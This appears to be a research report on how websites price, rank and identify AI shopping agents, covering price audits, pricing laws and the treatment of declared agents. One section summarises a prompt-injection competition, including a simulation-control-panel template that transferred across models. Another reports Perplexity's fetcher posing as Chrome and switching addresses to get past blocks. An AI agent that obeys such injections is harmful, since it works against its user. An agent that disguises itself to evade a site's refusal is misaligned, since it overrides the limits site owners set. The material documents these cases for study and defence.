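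Price steering means showing visitors different products, or the same products in a different order, to influence what they pay. Suppose a booking site shows Alice hotels at $180, $200 and $220, and Bob hotels at $160, $180 and $200. If each books the middle one, Alice pays $20 more, even though the site never quoted two prices for the same room.

Some price discrimination, such as student discounts, is popular. Steering is hard to distinguish from an honest attempt to show people what they want, because many sites sort their results by a vague criterion like "best match".

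### Separating discrimination from noise

Like spot checks, price audits can raise false alarms when stock changes or a shop runs random experiments. They can also raise false alarms when a large shop's data centres hold different copies of the price list. Auditors therefore send paired requests at the same moment from the same place, changing only one thing about the visitor.

*Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, 2014) added a control account, a duplicate of one of the visitors. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a shop charges Safari users more than Firefox users. The auditor sends one search from Safari and two identical ones from Firefox, and repeats this for many products over several days. Any difference between the two Firefox searches must be noise. If the Firefox searches differ on 3% of prices, while Safari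 and Firefox differ on 5%, the browser probably accounts for the extra two percentage points. The auditor still can't tell which prices the shop changed because of the browser.

On Expedia, the control account's results never matched those of its twin, but they did match those of some apparently unrelated accounts. Hannak and colleagues worked out that Expedia was using cookies to sort visitors into three test groups, two of which were shown more expensive hotels near the top of the page. Without the controls, they might have concluded that Expedia was steering people by browser or operating system. Expedia later confirmed that it ran extensive tests on its users.

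Detecting steering also requires a measure of how near the top a ranking places expensive products. Hannak and colleagues added up the prices in each list, giving less weight to those further down. The first two prices count in full, the third is divided by log₂ 3 (about 1.58), the fourth by log₂ 4, and so on. For hotels listed at $100, $200 and $300, the total is 100 + 200 + 189 = 489. With the most expensive hotel first, it is 300 + 200 + 63 = 563, the highest possible for these hotels. Dividing each total by that maximum gives scores of 0.87 and 1. If a group of visitors has consistently higher scores than the control group, it is seeing expensive products nearer the top.

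### What audits found between 2012 and 2014

Two Wall Street Journal investigations brought the subject to public attention in 2012. One found that the travel site Orbitz was showing more expensive hotels to Mac users, according to The Conversation's *Buyer beware online shopping prices vary user to user*. Orbitz ended the practice after a month. The other found that the office supplies retailer Staples varied its prices by the customer's estimated location and, as Mukherjee and Chang note, by how close that location was to a competitor's shop.

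Mikians and colleagues checked 600 products from 200 online sellers in July 2012. They first visited the sites using eight combinations of browser and operating system, and found no price differences in more than 20,000 measurements. Prices did vary by location on three sites. At Staples, the prices of 15 of 29 products varied between postcodes within Massachusetts, by up to 11%, and were generally higher on the outskirts than in large cities. Amazon's e-book prices varied much more between countries, although the cost of publishing rights might explain that.

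They also trained two browsers for a week, one on luxury sites and the other on discount sites. Both got the same price for any given product, but the first ten hotels listed on the travel site Cheaptickets cost 15% more on average for the "affluent" browser. The office supplier Shoplet charged visitors about 23% less if they arrived through a price-comparison site than if they came directly.

In a follow-up study, *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues (2013) gave a browser extension to 340 volunteers. When a volunteer highlighted a price, the extension requested the same page from 14 places around the world. The researchers then picked 21 retailers where the extension had revealed price differences, checked them daily for a week and collected 188,000 prices. Prices varied by 10% to 30% at most of these retailers, but because of how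 they were picked, this doesn't show that most online shops did the same. When the researchers held the location constant, the affluent and budget browsers again got identical prices.

Hannak and colleagues tested ten large retailers and six travel sites in the spring of 2014. They recruited 300 people, whose browsers ran 20 searches on each site through the researchers' server. The server repeated each search twice without cookies, once for comparison and once as a control. Nine of the 16 sites personalised something. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but individual differences could be large. One person saw a hotel at $633 that cost $565 in both searches without cookies.

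The researchers then used their own accounts and simulated browsers to find out what triggered the changes. These are the main results.

| What the site could recognise | What changed |
|---|---|
| A logged-in member | Cheaptickets and Orbitz took an average of $12 off about 5% of hotels |
| Safari on an iPhone or iPad | Travelocity took about $15 off about 5% of hotels |
| Any mobile browser | Home Depot put more expensive products near the top |
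| Chrome on Android | Home Depot changed about 6% of prices, for an average increase of $0.41 |
| Earlier clicks and bookings | Priceline reordered its hotels, but not by price |

Most of the experiments found no steering or discrimination, and none of the features tested made a difference on car-rental sites. The differences on Home Depot's site may have been accidental, since it ran separate versions for phones and desktop computers.

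Hannak and colleagues cite a study by Vissers and others that looked for price discrimination on the websites of 25 major airlines and found no evidence of it, which is surprising given how many travellers suspect airlines of tracking them. *An Empirical Study on Price Differentiation Based on System Fingerprints* (2017) also describes the study as finding no systematic price discrimination. However, an audit can rule out only the kinds of discrimination it tests for, and sites can change their pricing at any time.

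### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most important recent audit examined Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes five experiments from September 2025 in which 437 volunteers looked up the same products from the same store at the same time and sent in screenshots. Prices differed from one shopper to another. These differences could cost shoppers an extra $1,200 a year, according to *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025).

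Simultaneous visits to one store rule out most ordinary explanations for different prices, such as a price that changed overnight. But they don't show that Instacart used what it knew about each shopper, since a random price test would produce the same screenshots. In such a test, an agent could get the higher price without being recognised as an agent.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has better access to information about how companies set prices. In July 2024 it ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools to hand over information about "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set a price for each customer. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that such companies could draw on a shopper's precise location, browsing history, abandoned shopping carts and mouse movements, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC warns retailers to disclose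 when personal data shapes the prices*. Mouse movements are also among the clearest signs that a visitor is an AI agent, so some pricing companies may already collect the data they would need to recognise one.

The staff findings describe what the tools can do, not how often shops use them to raise prices. One example, in which a shop shows expensive baby thermometers to new parents, is hypothetical. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against publishing the findings because he considered them premature, and the full report had still not appeared in August 2026, according to Alston & Bird.

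Retailers say they mostly use personal data to give discounts. Jacobs reports in *Online shoppers in New York are seeing a new warning* that Chad Yoes, a former pricing executive at Walmart, said most big retailers weren't systematically raising prices for individuals on their main sites. He may be right, but when some customers get a discount, everyone else pays more than those customers. Cheaptickets charged members $12 less for certain hotels, so an agent that wasn't logged in would have paid the higher price even if the site didn't single out agents.

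The FTC's next study may settle some of this. On 28 October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including airlines and food-delivery platforms, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders*. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) says companies have 45 days to respond before the FTC can ask a court to compel them.

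### Disclosure rules and whether they cover agents

Since 10 November 2025, New York has required companies that set prices with an algorithm and a customer's personal data to display a notice next to the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation carries a fine of up to $1,000. The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the notice is misleading and infringes free speech, but a federal judge refused to block the law.

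Other governments have gone further. Maryland passed the first statewide bans in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *(I Always Feel Like) Somebody's Watching Me*. In July, New Jersey banned food shops and delivery platforms from using data such as browsing activity or purchase history to set individual prices, but exempted some loyalty discounts. The New York City Council approved a broader ban in November, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

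The FTC can't ban personalised pricing outright, but in August 2026 it proposed a policy under which hiding the practice could count as deceptive or unfair. A shop would have to disclose that it had personalised a price, the basis for doing so, and the kinds of data it used. CBS News' *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law* lists the FTC's examples, including a hotel that charges a guest more because it believes they are travelling to a funeral. The policy was still a draft in early December, according to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026).

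These rules probably leave a gap for agents. New York's law defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to "a specific consumer or device", as quoted in Mondaq's *Your Data, Your Price*. All of a vendor's users usually share one signature, so a hotel that charged every ChatGPT user €20 extra might not be using personal data. If the hotel used a name or number tied to one guest, it would be much more likely to need the notice. The FTC could argue that any secret surcharge misleads customers, because they expect everyone to see the same listed price, but its draft focuses on prices based on personal data.

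Even where a notice is required, an agent's user may never learn of it, because the shop can comply by putting the notice beside the price and the agent can report only the price.

### Why agents might get worse offers

Sites' past treatment of human shoppers gives some reason to expect that they will treat agents differently. Hannak and colleagues triggered the changes in prices and rankings at Travelocity and Home Depot by changing only the user-agent string, so the sites didn't need to know anything about the individual customer. Fetchers announce themselves in the same header, which means a site that can change a price for iPhones can also change it for ChatGPT-User.

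Companies also risk less embarrassment when they change prices or rankings for AI agents. Orbitz and Staples got bad publicity because people could compare what different visitors saw, but an agent's user rarely sees any version of the page.

Websites will also be able to link some agents to data about their users. When an agent logs in to a guest's hotel account, the hotel can use everything it already knows about that guest, and it also learns that software is making the choices. Hedges (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that shopping agents are part of the same system in which platforms use customer profiles to decide what to show and how much to charge. This claim is most plausible when the platform supplies the agent.

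### Why agents might get better offers

A higher price works only if the customer doesn't look elsewhere, and agents can compare prices across sellers in seconds (University at Buffalo, 2026). Bain's *Online grocery pricing for both humans and bots* warns grocers that agents may split an order between several shops, buying only the cheapest items from each. Bain is a consultancy that advises retailers, so its warning is at least a sign of what sellers fear.

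Suppose the hotel in the earlier example spends €300 to provide the three nights it sells for €420, a profit of €120. If it quotes agents €440 instead, it makes €140 on each booking, but its total profit falls if more than one booking in seven goes elsewhere. A competitor charges €435 with free cancellation, so an agent that checked both would have good reason to book there. The surcharge is safer for a hotel with no close competitor, such as the only one near a conference centre.

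Sellers may even offer agents discounts. The closest precedent is Shoplet's lower prices for visitors from comparison sites, because those visitors, like agents, have shown that they are shopping around. Travelocity's discounts for iPhone users may have had a similar purpose, since travel sites regarded mobile customers as a growing market. If the hotel cut its price for agents to €400, its profit on each booking would fall to €100, so the discount would increase total profit only if bookings rose by more than 20%.

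An agent can also get around some steering by repeating a search. When Hannak and colleagues cleared their cookies after every search on Expedia, 9% of the results matched those of the group that got cheaper hotels near the top. An agent could search a dozen times in a few minutes to find that version, which few people would do themselves.

A general surcharge on agents seems unlikely, at least for products that several sellers offer, judging by audits of the prices shown to human visitors. Where the audits identified what triggered a price change, the changes were mostly small, affected a minority of products, and were often discounts. But competition on price gives a dishonest hotel more reason to hide its cancellation fee. An agent that compares prices will pass over a hotel charging €440, but it can't account for a fee it never sees. Steering is also a greater danger than a surcharge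 when one booking platform controls the whole list, because the agent may not know which cheaper rooms the platform left out.

### No direct test

No published study appears to have compared the prices that websites show AI agents with those they show people. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much more an agent will pay when a seller adds a marketing cue, but it does not test whether sellers quote agents a different price.

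Hannak and colleagues came close, by accident, to testing whether sites show automated visitors different prices. They compared the prices recruits saw in their own browsers with those shown to PhantomJS, an automated browser, running without cookies. On the sites where more than 0.5% of prices differed, the recruits saw higher prices on average. That is mildly encouraging for agents, but the lack of cookies may explain the difference, and the results don't show how a site in 2026 would treat a visitor with OpenAI's signature.

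The study of altered facts outlined in the previous section could also record prices, but it would need to check many products on each site. If a site changed 5% of its hotel prices for agents, as Cheaptickets did for members, an auditor who checked only ten hotels would miss the changes about 60% of the time. The study would also need to follow each booking to the payment page, whereas Hannak and colleagues compared only the prices in search results.

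A test of whether websites treat visitors differently has to compare the pages themselves, not the agents' recommendations, because an agent can steer its own user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models identical lists with fixed prices, and eight of them recommended more expensive options to wealthier users.

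## What a website gains from knowing which agent is visiting

A website can learn three things about an AI agent: that it is an agent, which vendor or model is behind it, and which user it is working for. A Web Bot Auth signature usually reveals that the visitor is an agent and names the vendor. To identify the user, the site needs a login or a persistent identifier, or it has to guess from the agent's behavior.

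The hotel that hides its cancellation fee only needs to know that its visitor is an agent, because the trick works on any vendor's agent. Knowing the vendor would help the hotel a little if it wanted to show the altered page only to agents whose vendors reuse one fetched copy for many users. The vendor's identity matters more when a site doesn't change the facts but tries to influence the agent's choice, because different models respond differently to the same page.

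### How models choose between products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES to measure these responses. Its page shows eight products in two rows of four, copied from Amazon listings for products such as toothpaste and washing machines. The agent gets a screenshot and a request to buy something that would suit a typical person. For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and which products had a badge such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". This let them separate the effect of a product's position or badge from the appeal of the product itself.

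Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all more likely to choose a product if it had a low price, a high rating, a place in the top row or the "Overall Pick" badge, and less likely to choose one marked "Sponsored". A site could exploit these shared preferences without knowing which model was visiting.

The preferences varied much more in strength. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how much a seller could raise a product's price after each change without making the agent less likely to choose it.

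| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Gain an "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Gain 0.1 in average rating | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Double the number of reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite product listings without inventing any features. Three-quarters of the tests showed no significant change in sales, but some showed a large one. A new title for a desk pad, based on what GPT-4.1 had been buying, raised the pad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. The same title gained 5.3 points with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini, though the Gemini gain could have been chance.

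A seller would need to know the version as well. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from slightly favouring the bottom row to clearly favouring the top. One fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points, although the watch itself had not changed. A seller that knew only the vendor's name wouldn't learn of the switch until its sales changed.

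### Choosing where to put the dearer room

Suppose a hotel group's website shows eight equally good rooms in the ACES layout. Seven cost €400 for the stay and one costs €480, so the group makes €80 more whenever an agent picks the €480 room. The group has to decide where in the layout to put that room.

Allouah and colleagues fitted a model to their results that gives each product a score. The chance that an agent chooses a product is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. For GPT-4.1, being in the top row adds 1.045 to the score and being in the first column adds 1.122. The higher price subtracts 1.612 × ln(480/400), or 0.294. The more expensive room in the top left corner therefore scores 1.873, and *e*^1.873 is 6.51. The other seven rooms add up to 14.63, so GPT-4.1 picks the more expensive room 6.51/(6.51 + 14.63), or 31%, of the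 time.

The same calculation gives these chances for each position in the top row:

| Position of the €480 room | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 31% | 9% |
| Second | 22% | 10% | 6% |
| Third | 19% | 9% | 14% |
| Fourth | 12% | 9% | 12% |

If the three models visit equally often and the site can't tell them apart, it does best by putting the expensive room in the top left corner, where the room sells on 16% of visits. If the site recognises each model and uses the best position for it, the room sells on 22% of visits, so knowing the model is worth about €4.80 a visit. Knowing only that the visitor is an agent may be worth little here, because people also tend to favour the top of a page and the site might put the expensive room there anyway.

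These figures come from models released in 2025, shopping for users who had expressed no preferences. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 that the user was price-sensitive and instructed it to ignore position, it became much more responsive to price. Its estimated chance of choosing the expensive room in the top left corner falls from 31% to 6% under those instructions.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* tested sales phrases on seven models and also found that each model had its own weaknesses. The study raised the price of a product carrying a phrase such as "Only a few left in stock" until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of wording won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the price increase that brought this down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A seller who knew which wording worked best on a visiting model could charge much more than one who picked any wording that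 seemed to work.

A site can discover a model's biases without understanding how the model works. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) argues that platforms and sellers can find profitable tricks by trial and error. A signature would help by letting the site sort its sales records by AI vendor. The hotel group would need about 55 visits to each layout for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result showing that GPT-4.1 picks the expensive room more often in the first position (31% of the time) than in the second (10%). A large booking site could collect those visits in minutes and repeat the test after every model update, while a small hotel might need months.

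### Whether prompt injections work across models

If one prompt injection works on every model, a site can send it to all agents and gains little from knowing the vendor. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested whether injections work across models after a public competition in which 464 people tried to make 13 models do something harmful without revealing it to the user. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

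The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful injections on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those rates are high, given that injections often failed when repeated on the model they had originally worked on. Injections that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. For example, none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Variants of one template, in which the model is told that it is inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

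Knowing the vendor's name therefore helps a site little if its injection is strong, but more if it is weak, because the site can leave alone the models that would resist and might warn their users. The risk of such a warning may be small, however. In tests of 19 models, *INFUSE* (2026) found that injections compromised 19.6% of runs on average, while no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of its runs.

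The competition probably overstates how well injections transfer to real agents. Contestants knew the agent's earlier conversation and exactly which action to aim for, whereas a hotel knows neither. They could also adapt an injection that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make the successful attacks more alike.

Injections written by a computer search transfer much less well between models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested text strings optimised on the small open model Qwen3-4B. In one version of the test, the strings succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 1.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A site using this kind of attack therefore needs to know the model family. The search also needs access to the model's parameters, which aren't public for models such as Claude and Gemini, so the attack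 mainly threatens agents built on open models.

### What an agent's questions reveal about its user

A seller who knows the most a customer would pay can charge just under that. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether a shopping agent reveals that maximum. Claude Haiku 4.5 shopped for headphones on behalf of six imaginary customers, from a graduate student on a tight budget to an audiophile who had spent thousands on equipment. The agent saw a description of each customer but not their maximum price, which was between $50 and $500. A second copy of the model played the shop assistant, and a third read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

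The average estimate was $88 for the student and $510 for the audiophile. Across all six customers, the estimate rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar in the customer's hidden maximum. Removing every mention of the customer's job, possessions and circumstances from the transcripts reduced that rise only to 93 cents. The way the agent shopped had revealed the customer's budget. The student's agent, for instance, treated a $40 difference as a concern, while an audiophile's agent would have ignored it.

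In a second version, the agent had a maximum budget in dollars, instructions to keep it secret and no description of the customer. The estimates rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar of budget, and the estimate for a $500 budget was $222.

The researchers chose the maximum price for each description, so the experiment shows that a seller can work out what sort of customer an agent represents, but it doesn't show what a real person would pay. The same model also played every part, which may have made its behaviour easier to interpret. An agent that only reads a hotel's pages reveals less than one that discusses headphones with a shop assistant, though its searches and filters may still offer some clues.

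Even so, the result weakens the case for anonymous shopping agents. Mukherjee and Chang's anonymous shopper could withhold the customer's name and address and still reveal the customer's budget by haggling. Hiding the agent's vendor behind an anonymous credential wouldn't prevent this. An identifier tied to the user would make it worse, because the site could combine clues from several visits. Alavi and Nozari suggest that an intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic request before the seller sees it, though the recommendations would be less personal.

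### When the agent steers its own user

A site sometimes needs no information about the user, because the agent already has it and acts on it. In tests by Priyanshu and colleagues, the flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthier users cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poorer users. Even after opening just two of a user's emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a gap of $175.

The preference for more expensive flights might suit some wealthy travellers, but it persisted when users asked for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthier users and $128 to poorer ones, while the gaps for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 were about $20. A booking site could profit from this by including expensive flights in its results, even if it showed every visitor the same results. It could also treat the agent's choice as evidence of the user's wealth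 and use that evidence if it recognised the user on the next visit.

Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, a secret budget also concealed far more than a description did. Users may therefore protect themselves from both the seller and the agent's assumptions by giving the agent a price limit and few personal details.

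### Whether vendors and markets would correct the problem

Supporters of declaring an agent's identity can argue that its vendor will train it to resist the tricks sites aim at it. There is some evidence that models improve. When Dziemian and colleagues reused the competition's injections, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. They also gave each vendor the attacks that had succeeded against its models, so that it could train against them.

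But a vendor can do this training whether or not its agents declare themselves. Declaring would help only if it drew attacks that the vendor could collect and study. Some weaknesses are also hard to remove. Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, but this did not significantly change the position effects for Claude or GPT-4.1. A vendor might do better by shuffling the products before the model sees them, although this would discard any useful information in the site's ranking.

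The other counterargument is that dishonest sellers will lose business once agents stop trusting them, but this would deter an individual hotel only if agents could tell which hotel had cheated. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites research showing that sellers could write pages that made production search assistants promote their products and discredit competitors'. As more sellers did so, the assistants recommended every product less often. The researchers compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by cheating though all would be better off if nobody did.

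A booking platform has more reason to care, since it loses business when agents distrust any of its sellers, but it also has more control over what agents see. In Affonso's simulation, buyers' average benefit, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37.1% when the platform and its sellers both learned to exploit an agent's biases. When only the sellers did, and the platform ranked products by quality, it rose by 9.6%, because sellers of better products could afford more persuasive descriptions. But the simulated agent kept using the same platform however bad its purchases were, so the simulation can't show whether fear of losing customers would stop a real platform from exploiting agents' biases.

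### Telling the same site more or less about its visitors

No published experiment appears to have measured what a site gains from being told who is visiting. To measure this, researchers could build a test booking site and use software to adjust its layout, descriptions and fees for the highest profit. They would send it the same mix of people and agents under four conditions. In the first, visitors would declare nothing. In the second, the site would learn which visitors were agents. In the third, it would also learn each agent's vendor and model, and in the fourth, it would get a lasting identifier for each user.

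In every condition, the site could also try to recognise visitors from their connections, browser fingerprints and behaviour, as a real site can, so the comparison would measure what a declared identity adds to what the site could find out for itself. The experiment needs human visitors because showing them an altered page has to count against the site. The researchers would also update one of the models partway through to see how quickly the site adapted, and would record how much worse each user's booking was than the best one available.

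The experiment would need about 700 agent visits in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 16% to 22% in sales of the expensive room. If most of the site's extra profit appeared as soon as it knew which visitors were agents, hiding the vendor would protect users very little. If the profit rose mainly when the site learned the model, agents could identify themselves as agents at much less risk by using a credential that didn't name their vendor. A large rise only in the fourth condition would suggest that vendors can safely sign requests as long as they leave out their users' identities.

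## How websites treat declared and undeclared agents

Agents that declare themselves are easier for dishonest sites to target, so their vendors need something in return. Supporters of signing mostly promise better access, with fewer blocks and bot tests. The results so far are mixed. Some sites turn away declared agents, some undeclared agents get in, and several large companies decide by contract which agents may shop with them.

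### Who declares

Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's fetchers between September and November 2026. The first two identified themselves as ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, while xAI's identified itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac. Blocking data centres alone wouldn't have stopped xAI's fetcher, because only 38 of 100 randomly chosen requests came from hosting companies. It also sent a median of six requests per question, while the other two each sent a median of one.

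A fetcher that identifies itself may still not check the site's rules. Claude-User requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, but Chen and colleagues never saw ChatGPT-User request the file. OpenAI seems to have changed its practice, because when Cloudflare ran a similar test in August 2025, ChatGPT-User read the file and complied with it. Chen and colleagues' robots.txt files allowed every crawler, so their study shows that ChatGPT-User didn't check for a ban, but not that it disobeyed one.

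Fewer browser agents declare themselves. When Cloudflare created its category for signed agents in August 2025, the first members were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the browsing platforms Browserbase and Anchor Browser. According to Search Engine Journal, Google is testing signatures on only some requests from Google-Agent, its user-triggered fetcher, and on some other agents it hosts but hasn't named. In November 2026, Google published further guidance on recognising Google-Agent and letting it use a site (Montti, 2026, *Google Publishes Guidance For Google-Agent Crawler*).

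Other agents don't sign at all. Maynard, who works for Akamai, a company that sells protection against bots, names Meta's Muse and an agent called Instinct in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*. OpenAI's newer agents, called dots, sign when they browse from OpenAI's cloud but not when they use the customer's own computer.

| Agent | How it appears to a website |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | Gives its name, doesn't request robots.txt |
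| Claude-User | Gives its name, requests robots.txt |
| xAI's fetcher | Safari or Chrome on a Mac |
| ChatGPT agent | Chrome with OpenAI's signature |
| Google-Agent | Gives its name and signs some requests |
| OpenAI's dots | Signed from the cloud, unsigned from the user's computer |
| Comet and Muse | An ordinary browser |

### How far one altered page can spread

A page served to a declared fetcher can reach people other than the user whose question prompted the fetch. In Chen and colleagues' tests of consumer apps, ChatGPT and Claude answered one person's question using a page fetched for someone else in all three attempts. Grok did so in two of three attempts, and Gemini in none.

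If the hotel sends Claude-User the page without the cancellation fee, other guests may still get the shortened version a day later, even if the hotel restores the line within a minute. OpenAI's fetcher requested a changed page again after about 30 minutes, but even then about 60% of follow-up answers described the old version. For a set of popular homepages, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than a week old.

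xAI's disguise offers some protection, because the hotel can't pick out its fetcher by name or by a short list of addresses. But the fetcher doesn't run scripts, as Safari and Chrome normally would, so the hotel could notice the difference after sending it a page. If xAI's users then got an altered copy on a later visit, it could reach several of them too.

### What declared agents receive

In its announcement, Cloudflare doesn't say how often sites admit signed agents. It does say that its own remote browser signs its requests and always gets a bot score of 1, the value for traffic that is almost certainly automated. The signature confirms that the visitor is software. A site that blocks visitors with low scores would have to make an exception to admit signed agents, and the programme makes such exceptions easier to write but doesn't require them.

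In a small test by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one agent, Manus, which is a verified bot. This suggests that declaring can backfire, although ChatGPT agent, which normally signs its requests, got through.

EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon's robots.txt file now bars ChatGPT-User and OpenAI's search crawler by name. If ChatGPT-User no longer reads robots.txt, the ban may do little unless Amazon also enforces it on its servers. A robots.txt ban works best against vendors that cooperate, so a fetcher that behaves like Claude-User loses access while one that behaves like xAI's keeps it.

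Refusals can also last longer than a site intends. Chen and colleagues had their server return an error the first time a fetcher asked for a page, then fixed the page. Anthropic's service kept reporting the error and didn't try again during the test, which lasted up to 11 hours. OpenAI's tried again after about 25 minutes. A hotel whose bot filter refused Claude-User by mistake one morning might be missing from Claude's answers for the rest of the day. The owner may not know about the filter, because a site's network provider can block bots that the site's robots.txt allows, as Search Engine Journal's *AI Bot Management* warns.

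A page meant to help agents can be unreadable to some of them. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded Markdown files and then rejected them as an unsupported type, although it read the same text when the server labelled it as HTML. If a site sent Markdown to every fetcher it recognised, ChatGPT's users would get nothing from it, while an undeclared fetcher would get the HTML page and read it.

Charging for access puts declared agents at a similar disadvantage, because a site can bill only the fetchers it recognises. An agent's vendor can limit the cost by reusing pages. If it pays for one fetch and answers 50 users from the copy, the publisher gets paid once and can't tell how many answers used the page.

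### Access by agreement

Large companies have begun to set their own terms for agents that buy things. *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (Manic, 2026) describes three businesses that each responded differently in October 2026 to agents doing what their customers wouldn't do themselves. eBay bans agents that place orders without human review, except those with permission, such as OpenAI's (MediaPost, *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models*).

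Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* contrasts United Airlines, which prohibits outside agents from booking flights, with Walmart, which plans to admit Muse under conditions it agreed with Meta. Target has changed its terms to treat anything an agent buys as authorised by the shopper, which leaves the shopper responsible for the agent's mistakes. Banks have been stricter. Maynard reports that JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on 13 October, and that Citi, Schwab and Bank of America imposed similar restrictions within a week.

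Signatures could help enforce these agreements, but signing its requests doesn't get an agent an agreement. Walmart plans to allow Muse, which doesn't sign its requests, while Amazon's robots.txt bars ChatGPT-User, which identifies itself. If a start-up has no agreement, its agent may do worse than either of these on the sites where its users want to shop, even if the agent is honest and signs its requests.

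### Cloudflare and Perplexity

Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity began when site owners complained that their content still appeared in Perplexity's answers after they had barred its two declared bots in robots.txt and with firewall rules. Cloudflare then registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers described what was on the pages.

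According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared fetcher, an undeclared one visited with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. It used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and switched addresses when blocked again. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared fetcher and 3 to 6 million from the undeclared one. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the disguised traffic. Cloudflare tested ChatGPT in the same way and found that it stopped when blocked and did not send another fetcher.

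Perplexity replied that its agents fetch only what a person has asked for. That bears on whether sites should admit such visits, but it doesn't explain why a fetcher would change its name after a site had refused it.

The results from the test domains are strong evidence that Perplexity's answers included content from pages closed to all bots. The daily totals are harder to check because Cloudflare used unpublished machine learning and network signals to attribute the Chrome-like requests to Perplexity.

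The disguise worked against sites that blocked only Perplexity's declared bots. But Cloudflare says its paid bot detection scored all of the disguised traffic it saw as automated, and that none of it passed the challenges meant to let people through. So how much a vendor gained by not declaring its bots depended largely on how much protection a site had bought.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser agent that acts inside customers' accounts. Amazon says the companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping on its site, and that Perplexity later brought it back with the agent disguised as Chrome, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. In March 2026 a federal judge barred the agent from Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that it broke the anti-hacking law, according to The Indian Express'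 *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Perplexity argued on appeal that its own computers never entered Amazon's, while Amazon argued that the assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them.

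The Ninth Circuit appeals court sided with Perplexity on 4 August and lifted the ban. It reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon, and that a broader reading of a criminal law could expose ordinary users to prosecution. The judges limited the decision to the evidence before them. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* concludes that sites may now have to rely on their terms of service and technical barriers.

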